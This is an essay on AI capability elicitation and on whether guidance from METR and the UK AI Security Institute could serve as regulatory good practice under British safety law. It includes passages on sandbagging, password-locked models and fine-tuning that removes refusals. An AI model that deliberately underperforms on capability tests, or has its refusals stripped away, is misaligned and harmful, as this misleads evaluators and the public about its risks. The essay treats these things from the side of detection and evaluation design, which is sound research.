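# Is Published Guidance on AI Capability Elicitation Mature Enough to Serve as Regulatory Good Practice?

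## What is capability elicitation, and what does a regulator mean by good practice?

Capability elicitation is work done after an AI model's training to bring out its abilities so that testers can measure them. It is needed because a model's performance depends on how it is tested. A model that fails a task when asked one plain question may succeed when it can run code, try ten times and check its own answers. AI companies and governments use such tests to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. A result that understates a model's abilities can make an unsafe model look safe to release.

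Several bodies have published advice on how to do capability elicitation properly. They include METR, a US non-profit that tests advanced models; the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that leading AI developers set up; and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. British safety law offers one way to judge how far to rely on this advice. British safety regulators settle most cases by comparing what a company does with "good practice", a term to which they give a definite meaning. The published advice may or may not be fit to serve as good practice for AI testing.

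### What a test score depends on

The AI Security Institute lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can prompt the model to plan or to break the task into parts. They can give it tools, such as a command line or internet access. They can have it produce many answers and keep the best one, or have several copies of it criticise each other's work. They can also place it inside a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. All of these techniques use computation, so the score also depends on the inference budget, which is how much computation the model may use on a task. Testers usually count this in attempts or in tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and writes.

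According to research cited by the AI Security Institute, elicitation can improve a model's performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. This estimate is rough and surely varies by task, but if it is even approximately right, a tester who skips elicitation may as well be testing a model trained with far less computation.

Refusals can also make a model score below its actual ability. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test that counts refusals as wrong answers can miss what a model is able to do. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can remove the refusals and accustom a model to an unfamiliar kind of task. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can do the same.

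This makes a success stronger evidence than a failure. A model that completes a task without having been leaked the answer can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different set-up. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model could do with better elicitation. Under-elicitation is testing with too little effort or skill, so that the result understates what the model can do.

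A model's score can depend heavily on the set-up used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026: 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed a wider gap, 49.8% against 97.5%. The choice of set-up can also change which model looks strongest, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one with 81.2%.

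ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, described the two set-ups for an earlier model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The standard set-up is a minimal interface, the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses conversations that would otherwise outgrow the space available. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

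| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, adapted set-up | Cost, standard set-up | Cost, adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

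On the standard set-up, the model's performance depended heavily on reasoning effort, though it unexpectedly did better with no reasoning than with a little. On the adapted set-up, effort hardly mattered. A tester therefore cannot tune these settings one at a time and trust that the best value of each will carry over when the others change. The adapted set-up was the stronger test in this case, and it also cost less at every effort level.

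OpenAI had investigated in July how the set-up held back an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores had puzzled the company. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low scores to two features of the software. The software threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

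OpenAI had good reason to look for an explanation, because a low score on a well-known intelligence test is embarrassing. Developers welcome a low score on a test of bomb-making knowledge, so they have less reason to question it.

The standard score is still useful. ARC Prize uses it to compare models on equal terms, and uses the adapted set-up to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The adapted set-up is usually more relevant to assessing danger, since the people who might misuse a model will not limit themselves to a minimal interface. But even that set-up had no code tools. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own programs in a third set-up, the model wrote map readers, search algorithms and, for one maze game, separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. This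 is a problem when comparing the model with people who had no tools, but it matters much less when assessing what damage somebody could do with the model.

A regulator would have to decide when a company had done enough elicitation, but the work has no natural end point, because a tester can always write another prompt or pay for another thousand attempts. The AI Security Institute calls the work "part science, part craft" and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It also notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation, so the right amount of elicitation depends partly on which users the tester has in mind.

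### What the law means by "reasonably practicable"

British workplace safety law has long dealt with similar questions. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and local authorities enforce its main statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Act's general duties require employers and others to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), and mostly do not list precautions. Risk specialists more often speak of reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's new staff, treats the terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the wording of the relevant statute.

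The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of an underground road in a coal mine secure. HSE's principles for inspectors quote Lord Justice Asquith, who said the mine's owner had to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

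In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth taking only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under the *Edwards* test, the company must adopt the measure even when the costs exceed the benefits, unless it can prove that they are grossly disproportionate. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but clearly not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most cases fall between these extremes, and HSE has no formula for them.

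HSE interprets the test in ways that would matter to an AI developer. It will not consider a company's size or finances, so a small firm cannot justify omitting a precaution by saying that only a larger firm could afford it. HSE asks for a more rigorous argument when the initial risk is higher. It counts risks to the public as well as to a company's own staff, but only reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and welfare that the company has the power to control or mitigate. This is HSE's view of what the law requires, and the courts make the final decision.

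HSE wrote this guidance with mines, machine guards and chemical plants in mind, and it does not discuss AI models. This section applies the concept to AI testing to analyse what a regulator could do. It does not determine whether the 1974 Act, or any duty like it, already governs how a developer tests a model.

If a regulator did apply the *Edwards* test, elicitation would enter the calculation twice. First, it would help determine how much risk the safeguards are weighed against. A company that under-elicits its model will underestimate that risk, so even an honest calculation will make every safeguard, from tighter security to a delayed release, look less worthwhile than it is.

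Elicitation also counts as a sacrifice, because more testing takes researchers' time and computation and may delay a launch. A company could therefore argue that another month of it would be grossly disproportionate to anything it was likely to reveal. That argument would sometimes be fair. It would have been weak for GPT-6 Astra, at least on running costs, because the set-up that brought out more of the model's ability was the cheaper of the two, though those figures exclude the labour of building it. The argument is harder to judge when better elicitation is expensive and nobody knows beforehand whether it will reveal anything.

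### Good practice and best practice

Inspectors seldom do the *Edwards* calculation from scratch. They compare what a company does with good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines as any standard of risk control that HSE has "judged and recognised" as enough to comply with the law, provided that a company applies it properly to a case it fits. Even a sensible or widely admired standard is not good practice until HSE has examined and accepted it, which HSE does only under certain conditions.

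HSE notes that "best practice", unlike good practice, usually means a standard of risk control above the legal minimum. A company may follow best practice because it wants to lead its field or has promised its staff extra protection, but its competitors do not break the law by doing less. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it, and it allows a company to drop from its own stricter standard to the one the law requires.

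This is easy to get wrong in AI, where people use "best practice" for almost any sound advice. The AI Security Institute, for example, calls its recommendations an "elicitation best practices checklist", which in HSE's vocabulary would mean a list of things a developer may decline to do. The institute presumably doesn't mean that, and the label doesn't determine whether a regulator could treat the contents as the least testing effort it would accept as lawful.

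HSE also does not assume that common practice is good practice, because even a universal practice may fail to reduce risks as far as the law requires. If all the leading AI developers tested their models with the same basic scaffold, that would not make the scaffold adequate.

Another problem is that HSE's definition of good practice covers standards "for controlling risk", whereas an elicitation experiment only helps people judge how dangerous a model might be. Excluding elicitation guidance on that basis seems too strict. HSE treats the choice of precautions as part of the risk assessment that the law obliges companies to carry out, and it expects the rigour of that assessment to match the hazard. A standard for elicitation would set out what a rigorous assessment of a model consists of. But it would be good practice only for finding risks, and a developer could follow it fully and still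 do nothing useful about the risks it found.

The law already supplies a test, but HSE also uses a recognised benchmark for reasons of consistency and cost. Two inspectors who each weigh risk against sacrifice may spend a long time doing so and still reach different answers about identical factories. Most hazards have only a few sensible precautions, and whoever drew up the good practice has already considered their cost, their feasibility and the risk that remains. A company that follows it need not repeat that analysis, although its legal duty stays the same. If the company prefers another method, it must satisfy HSE that the method works at least as well.

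A recognised standard would be even more attractive in AI. Without one, a regulator deciding whether a developer should have spent another fortnight on elicitation would need to know the chance that the extra work would have exposed a dangerous ability, the chance that somebody would have used that ability, the harm that would have followed, and the cost of the delay. Nobody has good figures for the first three. With a standard, the regulator could ask much simpler questions, such as whether the testers gave the model tools, whether they dealt with refusals, and how many attempts they allowed. The regulator and the developer would then argue about whether the standard suited the model and whether the developer had applied it properly. HSE says much of its discussion with companies is already about questions of this kind.

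HSE may, however, require measures beyond good practice where a single event could harm large numbers of people and the circumstances go beyond what the good practice covers. In such cases it also gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments that failure is improbable. A new technology may have no relevant good practice. A company must then follow what exists as far as it applies, ask what more it could do, and return to HSE's "first principles" by comparing risk and sacrifice directly. The most advanced AI models are new and the harms that worry their testers are large, so a developer that followed an accepted elicitation standard in full might still have to show why it did no more.

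## What must guidance satisfy before a regulator can treat it as good practice?

In a 2003 text for its inspectors, HSE explained how it decides whether to accept a standard as good practice. The text covers where a standard may come from, what its writers must have considered, and how far a company can rely on it.

### Where good practice comes from

HSE lists Approved Codes of Practice first, followed by its own guidance. It may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and guidance agreed by a body representing an industry or occupation, such as a trade federation. Even an unwritten practice can qualify if an industry has established it and can define it well.

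Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses nearly the same list. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, its guide for inspectors, ranks the sources by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes come first, then regulators' published guidance, then other written sources, then unwritten practice.

Approved Codes come first because the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 gives them a special effect in criminal cases. Failing to follow a code is not itself an offence, but if prosecutors prove that a company did not follow a provision relevant to the alleged offence, the court must treat that part of the case as proved unless the company shows it met its duty in some other way. Suppose a code specified that testers should give a model a command line when testing its hacking ability. Following that provision would be enough on that point, but a developer that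 left out the command line would have to satisfy the court that its tests met the legal duty without it.

HSE may write the code itself or approve all or part of one that somebody else wrote, so a text by a research group or an industry association could in principle acquire this status. Before approving a code or a revision to it, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it thinks appropriate, and obtain the consent of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. The code must also give practical guidance on an existing duty in health and safety law, so HSE could approve a code on elicitation only if elicitation fell under such a duty.

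Guidance without this approval has no such effect. ONR describes good practice as a regulatory policy concept that "has no legal basis". A court will probably find the regulator's view of good practice persuasive, but no law requires a company to follow it.

### What HSE checks

HSE must be satisfied that a practice is "correctly formulated" before accepting it, whatever its source. Paragraph 3.9 of HSE's text lists the conditions, most of which also apply to elicitation.

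The practice must take account of the risk to individuals and society, the costs and benefits of the proposed measures, their technical feasibility, and how much control over the risk they achieve. For elicitation guidance, the writers should have considered what the testing costs, whether competent testers can carry it out, and how much of the elicitation gap it closes. The last is the hardest because nobody can observe a model's full ability directly. Testers can only show that one method brings out more than another.

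HSE also wants good practice to remove hazards or control them at source, with as little reliance as possible on procedures and protective equipment. For example, it is better for a factory to stop using a toxic solvent than to issue masks. A standard for AI safeguards could follow the same order, for instance by preferring a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent to one that has learned to refuse requests for instructions. Elicitation does not remove hazards, so this condition barely applies to it, and it would be unreasonable to reject elicitation guidance for failing to meet it.

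The remaining conditions are about clarity. A standard must define its scope and when it applies, and it must be possible to specify clearly, either in writing or as a well-defined practice that an industry has adopted. Elicitation guidance would have to identify the models and dangers it covers, and probably the kind of attacker it assumes. Its instructions would have to be definite enough for an inspector to check whether a developer had followed them. An instruction to "make a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities" might be sound advice, but it would be too vague to check.

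ONR largely resolves, in its own field, the earlier doubt about whether a method of finding risks can be good practice. Its examples of a "practice" include risk analysis methodologies, alongside equipment, training and operating instructions. It also uses good practice to judge whether duties other than reducing risk have been met, such as a duty to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. An AI regulator that took the same approach could treat an elicitation method as good practice for assessing a model.

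### How far a company can rely on it

HSE expects companies to apply relevant good practice as a minimum. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how it makes decisions, HSE says this holds "irrespective of specific risk estimates". A company therefore cannot skip good practice even if its own calculations show that the risk is low.

This rule would be particularly useful for elicitation, because a developer that under-elicits a model could otherwise cite its own low risk estimate as a reason not to test harder. A fixed minimum prevents this by requiring the developer to do the specified testing before anyone relies on its estimate.

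A developer that prefers a different elicitation method would find it hard to show that its method works at least as well as the standard one. The obvious test is to run both on the same model, which costs more than using the standard method alone. Still, a developer that has made this comparison on several earlier models might have a fair case for dropping the standard method on the next.

Following good practice may be enough on its own to show that a company has reduced risk as far as the law requires. But in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of hazardous industries, HSE makes the company responsible for showing that the practice is relevant and up to date. HSE also warns that existing guidance can be too narrow. Most guidance for onshore industries, for example, does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Elicitation guidance could have a similar gap if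 it covered a model's ordinary customers but not somebody who steals the weights.

For high-hazard cases that good practice does not fully cover, HSE expects a company to take these steps:

1. Review the ways in which an accident could happen and its arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating one.
2. Identify the relevant good practice.
3. Comply with it as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measures would reduce the risk further.
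5. Adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

Suppose an accepted standard covered models that answer questions about biology, and a developer had built a model that could also operate laboratory equipment. The developer would run the standard's tests, then consider what else might reveal a dangerous ability, such as fine-tuning the model on laboratory work or giving it a much larger inference budget. The developer would have to run these further tests unless the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

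ONR goes a little further than HSE, whose example combines a large hazard with a gap in the standard's coverage. ONR treats good practice as usually only a starting point whenever the circumstances are novel or the underlying risk is high. Under this approach, a developer of the most advanced models could rarely rely on meeting the standard alone.

HSE's note on hazardous industries gives inspectors rough numbers for judging gross disproportion. Inspectors divide the cost of preventing one death by about £1 million, the value the note places on preventing a death. For risks so low that most people accept them, the cost might become grossly disproportionate once this ratio passes one or two. For risks that are almost unacceptable, the ratio must be at least ten. A measure that cost £20 million and prevented four deaths would have a ratio of five, so a company might be able to refuse it if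 the risk were already low, but not if the risk were almost unacceptable.

Testers lack the figures to do that calculation for another month of elicitation, but HSE's note covers such cases. When the uncertainty is large, or the worst outcome would harm many people, HSE expects companies to adopt measures that are reasonable on their face. This favours more testing, though inspectors and developers could easily disagree about what looks reasonable.

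The nuclear industry may soon have a firmer definition of "grossly disproportionate". In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to a review of nuclear regulation, the UK government promised to define the term in legislation and hoped to finalise the change by the end of the year. That timetable may slip. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

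When a standard improves, HSE also expects a company with an older plant to examine whether it can bring the plant up to the new standard, and to make the upgrades that are reasonably practicable. Retrofitting a refinery can cost so much that the law does not require it. Retesting a released model with a better scaffold is usually far cheaper, so a developer would have a weaker excuse for leaving an old result in place.

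### How the nuclear regulator chooses what is relevant

ONR tells its inspectors that "good" in "relevant good practice" means good enough to meet the legal duty, as it does for HSE. "Relevant" means the practice fits the particular case, which depends on the source's standing, the legal requirement and the circumstances. ONR also discourages companies from mixing several standards where one authoritative standard covers the whole matter, though it accepts that a mixture is sometimes justified. Without such a rule, a developer with several elicitation documents could take the least demanding part of each.

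The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has recently become more cautious about calling even its own advice good practice. Its October 2025 guide says that its safety assessment principles, the main criteria its inspectors use, represent relevant good practice. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) calls most of them only "a source of potential good practice", which inspectors apply where it suits the circumstances. Companies may still depart from the principles if they show equivalent safety outcomes.

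The government said in its response that companies should do more to identify relevant good practice themselves, including practice from other high-hazard industries, and that regulators' guidance should be "a flexible tool, not a checklist". ONR has since published a policy on the subject which, according to Wangmo, lets inspectors consider sources ranging from Approved Codes to wider industry and international material.

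An AI regulator that copied this arrangement could consider almost any serious elicitation document straight away. A developer could cite the document, and an inspector could ask why a developer had ignored it. But the developer and inspector would have to argue about its merits each time, and recognised good practice is meant to avoid such arguments.

### Three tests for elicitation guidance

This material suggests three tests for the published guidance: authority, consensus and stability. HSE does not set them out in this form, but they seem most likely to determine whether a regulator could rely on a document about AI testing.

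The authority test comes from the ranking of sources. HSE says its staff can often rely on "authoritative documented sources", by which it mainly means Approved Codes and its own guidance. The test is therefore who issued a document and whether a regulator has accepted it as a way to meet a legal duty.

The consensus test comes from HSE, which decides what good practice is "by consensus", after discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, suppliers, safety professionals and other government departments. Unions matter because they represent people exposed to the risk. With a dangerous AI model, the people exposed are mostly members of the public, so agreement among developers would not be enough. Competing practices also cause trouble for inspectors. In *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which deals with the design of plant and equipment, HSE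 accepts that when companies use a variety of practices, it "may be open to debate" which of them is good practice.

The stability test comes from HSE's duty to keep its acceptance of good practice under review, because new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A standard must also last long enough for companies to plan around it and for inspectors to learn it. ONR issued its current guide in October 2025 and scheduled the next review for January 2029. That interval would be far too long for AI, so the table below uses one year. This figure is a judgement, not an HSE requirement, but a much shorter interval would barely leave time to consult on one revision before the next was due.

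| Test | Pass | Partly pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A regulator that enforces a relevant duty has recognised the document as a way to meet it. | A government body, standards body or industry body issued it, but no such regulator has recognised it. | It rests only on the reputation of the organisation or researchers who wrote it. |
| Consensus | Developers, independent testers and public bodies agree on the methods and on the choices that most affect results, and developers follow them. | They agree on general methods but not on those choices, or only one of these groups agrees. | They disagree about the methods themselves, or the document records one organisation's view that nobody else has adopted. |
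| Stability | Its principles and specific settings stay valid for at least a year, and a named body keeps them under review. | Its principles last a year but its settings do not, or nobody has undertaken to review it. | New models or methods overtake even its principles within a year. |

A draft can only partly pass the authority test, because a regulator could not sensibly hold companies to wording that may still change. The "choices that most affect results" include how many attempts a model gets, which tools it has and whether testers fine-tune it. If two documents both recommend "adequate" attempts, but one tester reads that as ten and another as a thousand, there is very little agreement between them.

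A document's results on these criteria should not be averaged, because a regulator can fix some shortcomings but not others. It can give a document authority by recognising it, so a document that lacks only authority may be nearly ready for use. It cannot make experts agree or keep a method current by decree. A lack of stability would be especially harmful in this field, because outdated elicitation tends to make models look safer than they are.

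HSE would be more lenient than these tests in some respects. It can recognise guidance that a trade body's members agreed among themselves, which is a danger in AI where those members are the companies being tested. It also expects good practice to change as knowledge improves and costs fall. Under its design guidance, when some companies achieve a higher standard, inspectors may reasonably challenge others on whether that standard has become good practice. A document that needed frequent revision could therefore still satisfy HSE if somebody kept it current.

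In other respects HSE asks for more. If a government published one sentence telling developers to use the best available elicitation methods, it might pass all three tests, because every expert could agree with it and it would never go out of date, and still be useless to an inspector. HSE's conditions on scope, specification and the level of control achieved would exclude it, so they are needed as well as the tests. But meeting these conditions makes it harder to keep guidance stable. An instruction to use a particular scaffold with a particular number of attempts is easy to check, but it will go out of date much sooner than an instruction to try several scaffolds and report the best result.

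### The American definition of a consensus standard

The US government has a more formal idea of consensus. OMB (2016), the White House's budget and management office, set it out in Circular A-119, which tells federal agencies how to use standards. A "voluntary consensus standard" must come from a body whose process has five features:

- **Openness:** interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, and the procedures are transparent.
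- **Balance:** a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- **Due process:** participants get adequate notice, time to review drafts, access to each other's objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts.
- **Appeals:** an impartial process handles complaints about procedure.
- **Consensus:** the parties reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections.

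Agencies must use consensus standards rather than ones the government writes for its own use, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. If no suitable consensus standard exists, they may use other standards or develop their own.

OMB's definition of a standard expressly includes test methods, so elicitation guidance fits it better than it fits HSE's definition of good practice. OMB adds that mainly empirical test methods will ordinarily need less scrutiny from agencies than standards that depend on less objective factors. Elicitation may not qualify for less scrutiny, because much of it still depends on the tester's skill and judgement.

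The main difference is that OMB defines a consensus standard by the process that produced it, while HSE's conditions mostly concern the content of the guidance. OMB also tells agencies to consider how much protection a standard gives, whether its wording is too detailed or not detailed enough, how knowledge has changed since its last revision, and how its publisher maintains it. An agency can therefore find a standard unsuitable even if it meets the definition. Guidance that a few AI developers agreed among themselves would not meet OMB's definition, however good its methods were, because it would lack balance, but HSE could recognise it if the methods met its conditions.

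## What do METR, the UK AI Security Institute and the International Network tell testers to do?

METR wrote the most detailed of these instructions, *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (METR, 2024). They are meant to help testers find out whether a model can carry out long, harmful projects without human guidance, though much of the method would suit tests for other dangers. Testers who follow them try to estimate what the model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it, which may be more than it does during the test.

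METR aims that high for several reasons. Someone who steals the model, or who works for the company that made it, can modify it to make it more capable. Even if nobody can modify it, users of a widely released model will try prompts and tools that the testers never thought of. METR also worries that developers could cheat by adjusting a model to fail the tasks in the test while leaving it just as capable elsewhere. Active elicitation makes this kind of cheating harder.

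### Basic elicitation

Testers need a development set of tasks to practise on and a held-out set for the final score. METR also published an example protocol for the whole evaluation, from running the tasks to deciding on precautions. In it, METR suggests using the public part of its task collection for development and the unpublished part for the final score.

Testers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, which means pursuing a goal on its own over many steps. They then put it in the best scaffold they have. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the output, and keep going on tasks too long for it to read all at once. METR offers some simple scaffolds but expects developers to have much better ones.

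METR tells teams with several versions of the model or scaffold to use the one that scores highest, or explain why they expected the versions they ran to do best. It also gives a quick check for poor preparation. If the new model is noticeably worse than older ones at basic things, such as following instructions or using its tools in the right format, the testers need to prepare it further.

### Sorting the failures

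The model will still fail some tasks after this. METR's main idea is that testers should treat those failures differently depending on how easily somebody could fix them.

| Type of failure | Examples | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds. A bug cuts off the task instructions. The model submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. | Fix or allow for every one, including those in the held-out set. |
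| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. It struggles to use information from earlier in the task. | Try hard to fix them on the development set, but leave any that appear in the held-out set. |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. | Either treat them as spurious, or make a reasonable attempt on the development set and leave the rest. |

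A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, whereas an easy fix for a tradeoff on one task may cause trouble on another. For example, if testers tell the model to check its work less, it will finish the long tasks but make more mistakes on the tricky ones.

METR gives some tests for recognising a spurious failure that comes from a bad habit. An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct the failure, GPT-4 could learn to spot it, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, training can probably fix a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but one that errs in both directions may simply have poor judgement, which is a real limitation.

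On the development set, the testers find the most important causes of failure, work on them and run the tasks again. They can stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the top five causes. Five is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives the testers a stopping point that an outsider can check.

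Testers then run the held-out set. If a spurious failure appears, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue from that point, or count the run as a success even though the model never finished the task. METR allows this last option because it wants to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making testers do all of that work. This also leaves developers with little to gain from leaving easy problems unfixed, since testers will correct for them anyway.

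The weak point is sorting failures into real and spurious ones, because a developer that wants a low score has a reason to call a failure real when a day's work would fix it. METR acknowledges on its resources page that testers will underestimate the model if they misclassify fixable failures as real, and overestimate it if they are too quick to call failures spurious. It adds that some fixable limitations may never show up as a specific failure to classify.

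METR wants testers to read every held-out run that fell short of the best possible score and record why the model failed. An outside reviewer can then catch some problems by reading the same transcripts and checking whether each remaining failure is of a type the testers were allowed to leave.

### Checks before a result counts

METR lists warning signs that a test has gone wrong. Success rates should fall as tasks get harder, so a model that does badly even on fairly easy tasks may need better elicitation. Very uneven scores on one task are another warning sign. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on six attempts, the task may be ambiguous, the software may sometimes crash, or the model may be making lucky guesses.

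A much higher score on the development set than on the held-out set suggests overfitting, meaning the testers have tailored the set-up too closely to the tasks they practised on. METR recommends that testers also try a less tailored version, in case overfitting is lowering the final score.

Other rules make it harder to push the score down. Testers may exclude or repeat runs for spurious failures, but if this significantly lowers the total, METR treats it as evidence of gaming. Testers who think a model has memorised a task need more than a surprisingly good result before they throw out a high score. They need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotation of an existing solution. These rules make it easier to discount a failure than a success, which is sensible when the main danger is an understated result.

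METR would also like testers to try the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, and check that the score looks reasonable. They could go further and use a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide its abilities unless the user supplies a password. If the procedure works, locking the model should not change its final score. This is a useful check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, but METR did not make it a firm requirement.

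Finally, the testers write a report and sign two declarations, one that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and one that any safety margin (an allowance for abilities that later techniques may unlock) is large enough. They need not rule out that another team might find an improvement after trying a hundred strategies. METR suggests testing these declarations later by having another team try to beat the result and comparing the prediction with what the model eventually did.

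METR acknowledges that it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or shown by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### How much further work improved GPT-4

METR did test a closely related question, how much a model improves with work after its initial training. It built agents on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of GPT-4: the raw model, the version OpenAI first released, and a June 2023 update. All three GPT-4 versions ran in the same basic scaffold, which let them run commands and Python programs.

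METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in stages. It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tools, then added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and handling images. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained by METR on 8,947 human ratings of actions, picked the best one.

The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, broken servers, two beginners' hacking exercises, difficult science questions and rough numerical estimates. METR had used none of these tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and performance had levelled off by that point.

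The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% (±2 percentage points) of the tasks. The June version reached 30% (±6) in the same scaffold, and METR's improvements raised that to 38% (±6). OpenAI's work after the initial training therefore raised the success rate about sixfold. METR compares this gain with the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR's own eight-point improvement was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. The result only weakly supports this conclusion, because the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points, according to a rough calculation that treats METR's error ranges as independent.

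There are other reasons to treat the measured gains with caution. They may be too large because METR spent only a day or two trying to prompt the raw model well and chose tasks of a suitable difficulty for these agents. But METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's limited public service, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks were also mostly unrelated to dangerous abilities, which developers may have done less to bring out. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

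METR also ran two agents built on existing open-source designs, AutoGPT and ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic agent with the same model. A developer can therefore give a model a scaffold and still under-elicit it, so a regulator who asks only whether the testers used a scaffold will learn very little.

### From the experiment to a safety margin

METR says the experiment "could inform" the safety margin that testers add to a result. The way METR's example protocol turns a set of results into a score helps show where the margin would go.

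The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels according to how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, level 1 tasks about four to 16, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. The testers work out the model's average success rate at each level and add the seven rates together to get a total, *L*. They convert this into a "horizon" in hours:

*H* = 4^*L* / 60

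Suppose a model succeeds on all the level 0 tasks, 94% of level 1, 80% of level 2, 50% of level 3, 10% of level 4 and none of the harder tasks. Its success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. The testers then raise this figure to allow for abilities that more elicitation or training might add, and compare it with the thresholds at which the developer has promised to take precautions.

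METR does not say how much to add. The amount matters because adding half a level doubles the horizon, from 1.7 hours to 3.4 in this example. Testers cannot reuse the eight-point gain from the GPT-4 experiment, because it is measured in percentage points on one mixed set of tasks and does not convert into hours. A gain of eight points also means something different for a model that began at 5% than for one that began at 90%. The experiment does suggest that the margin should be much larger for a raw model than for one that a developer has already trained well as an agent.

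METR offered one cautious figure for decisions, a horizon of one hour. It thought a model below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold.

### What METR has revised since

METR labelled all these resources version 0.1 and hoped to improve them, but its resources page still carried that label in November 2025. METR's later revisions mostly concern the tasks and how it calculates results.

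METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a new task suite and moved METR's tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source system that the AI Security Institute developed. By then METR was reporting a different kind of horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It recalculated this for 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, and most of the new estimates fell within the old ranges of uncertainty. It could not retest every model because some were no longer available and others would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

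The tasks were also becoming too easy. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original horizon estimates took people eight hours or less. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models approached the limits of the task suite. Correcting one statistical mistake had cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those for older models.

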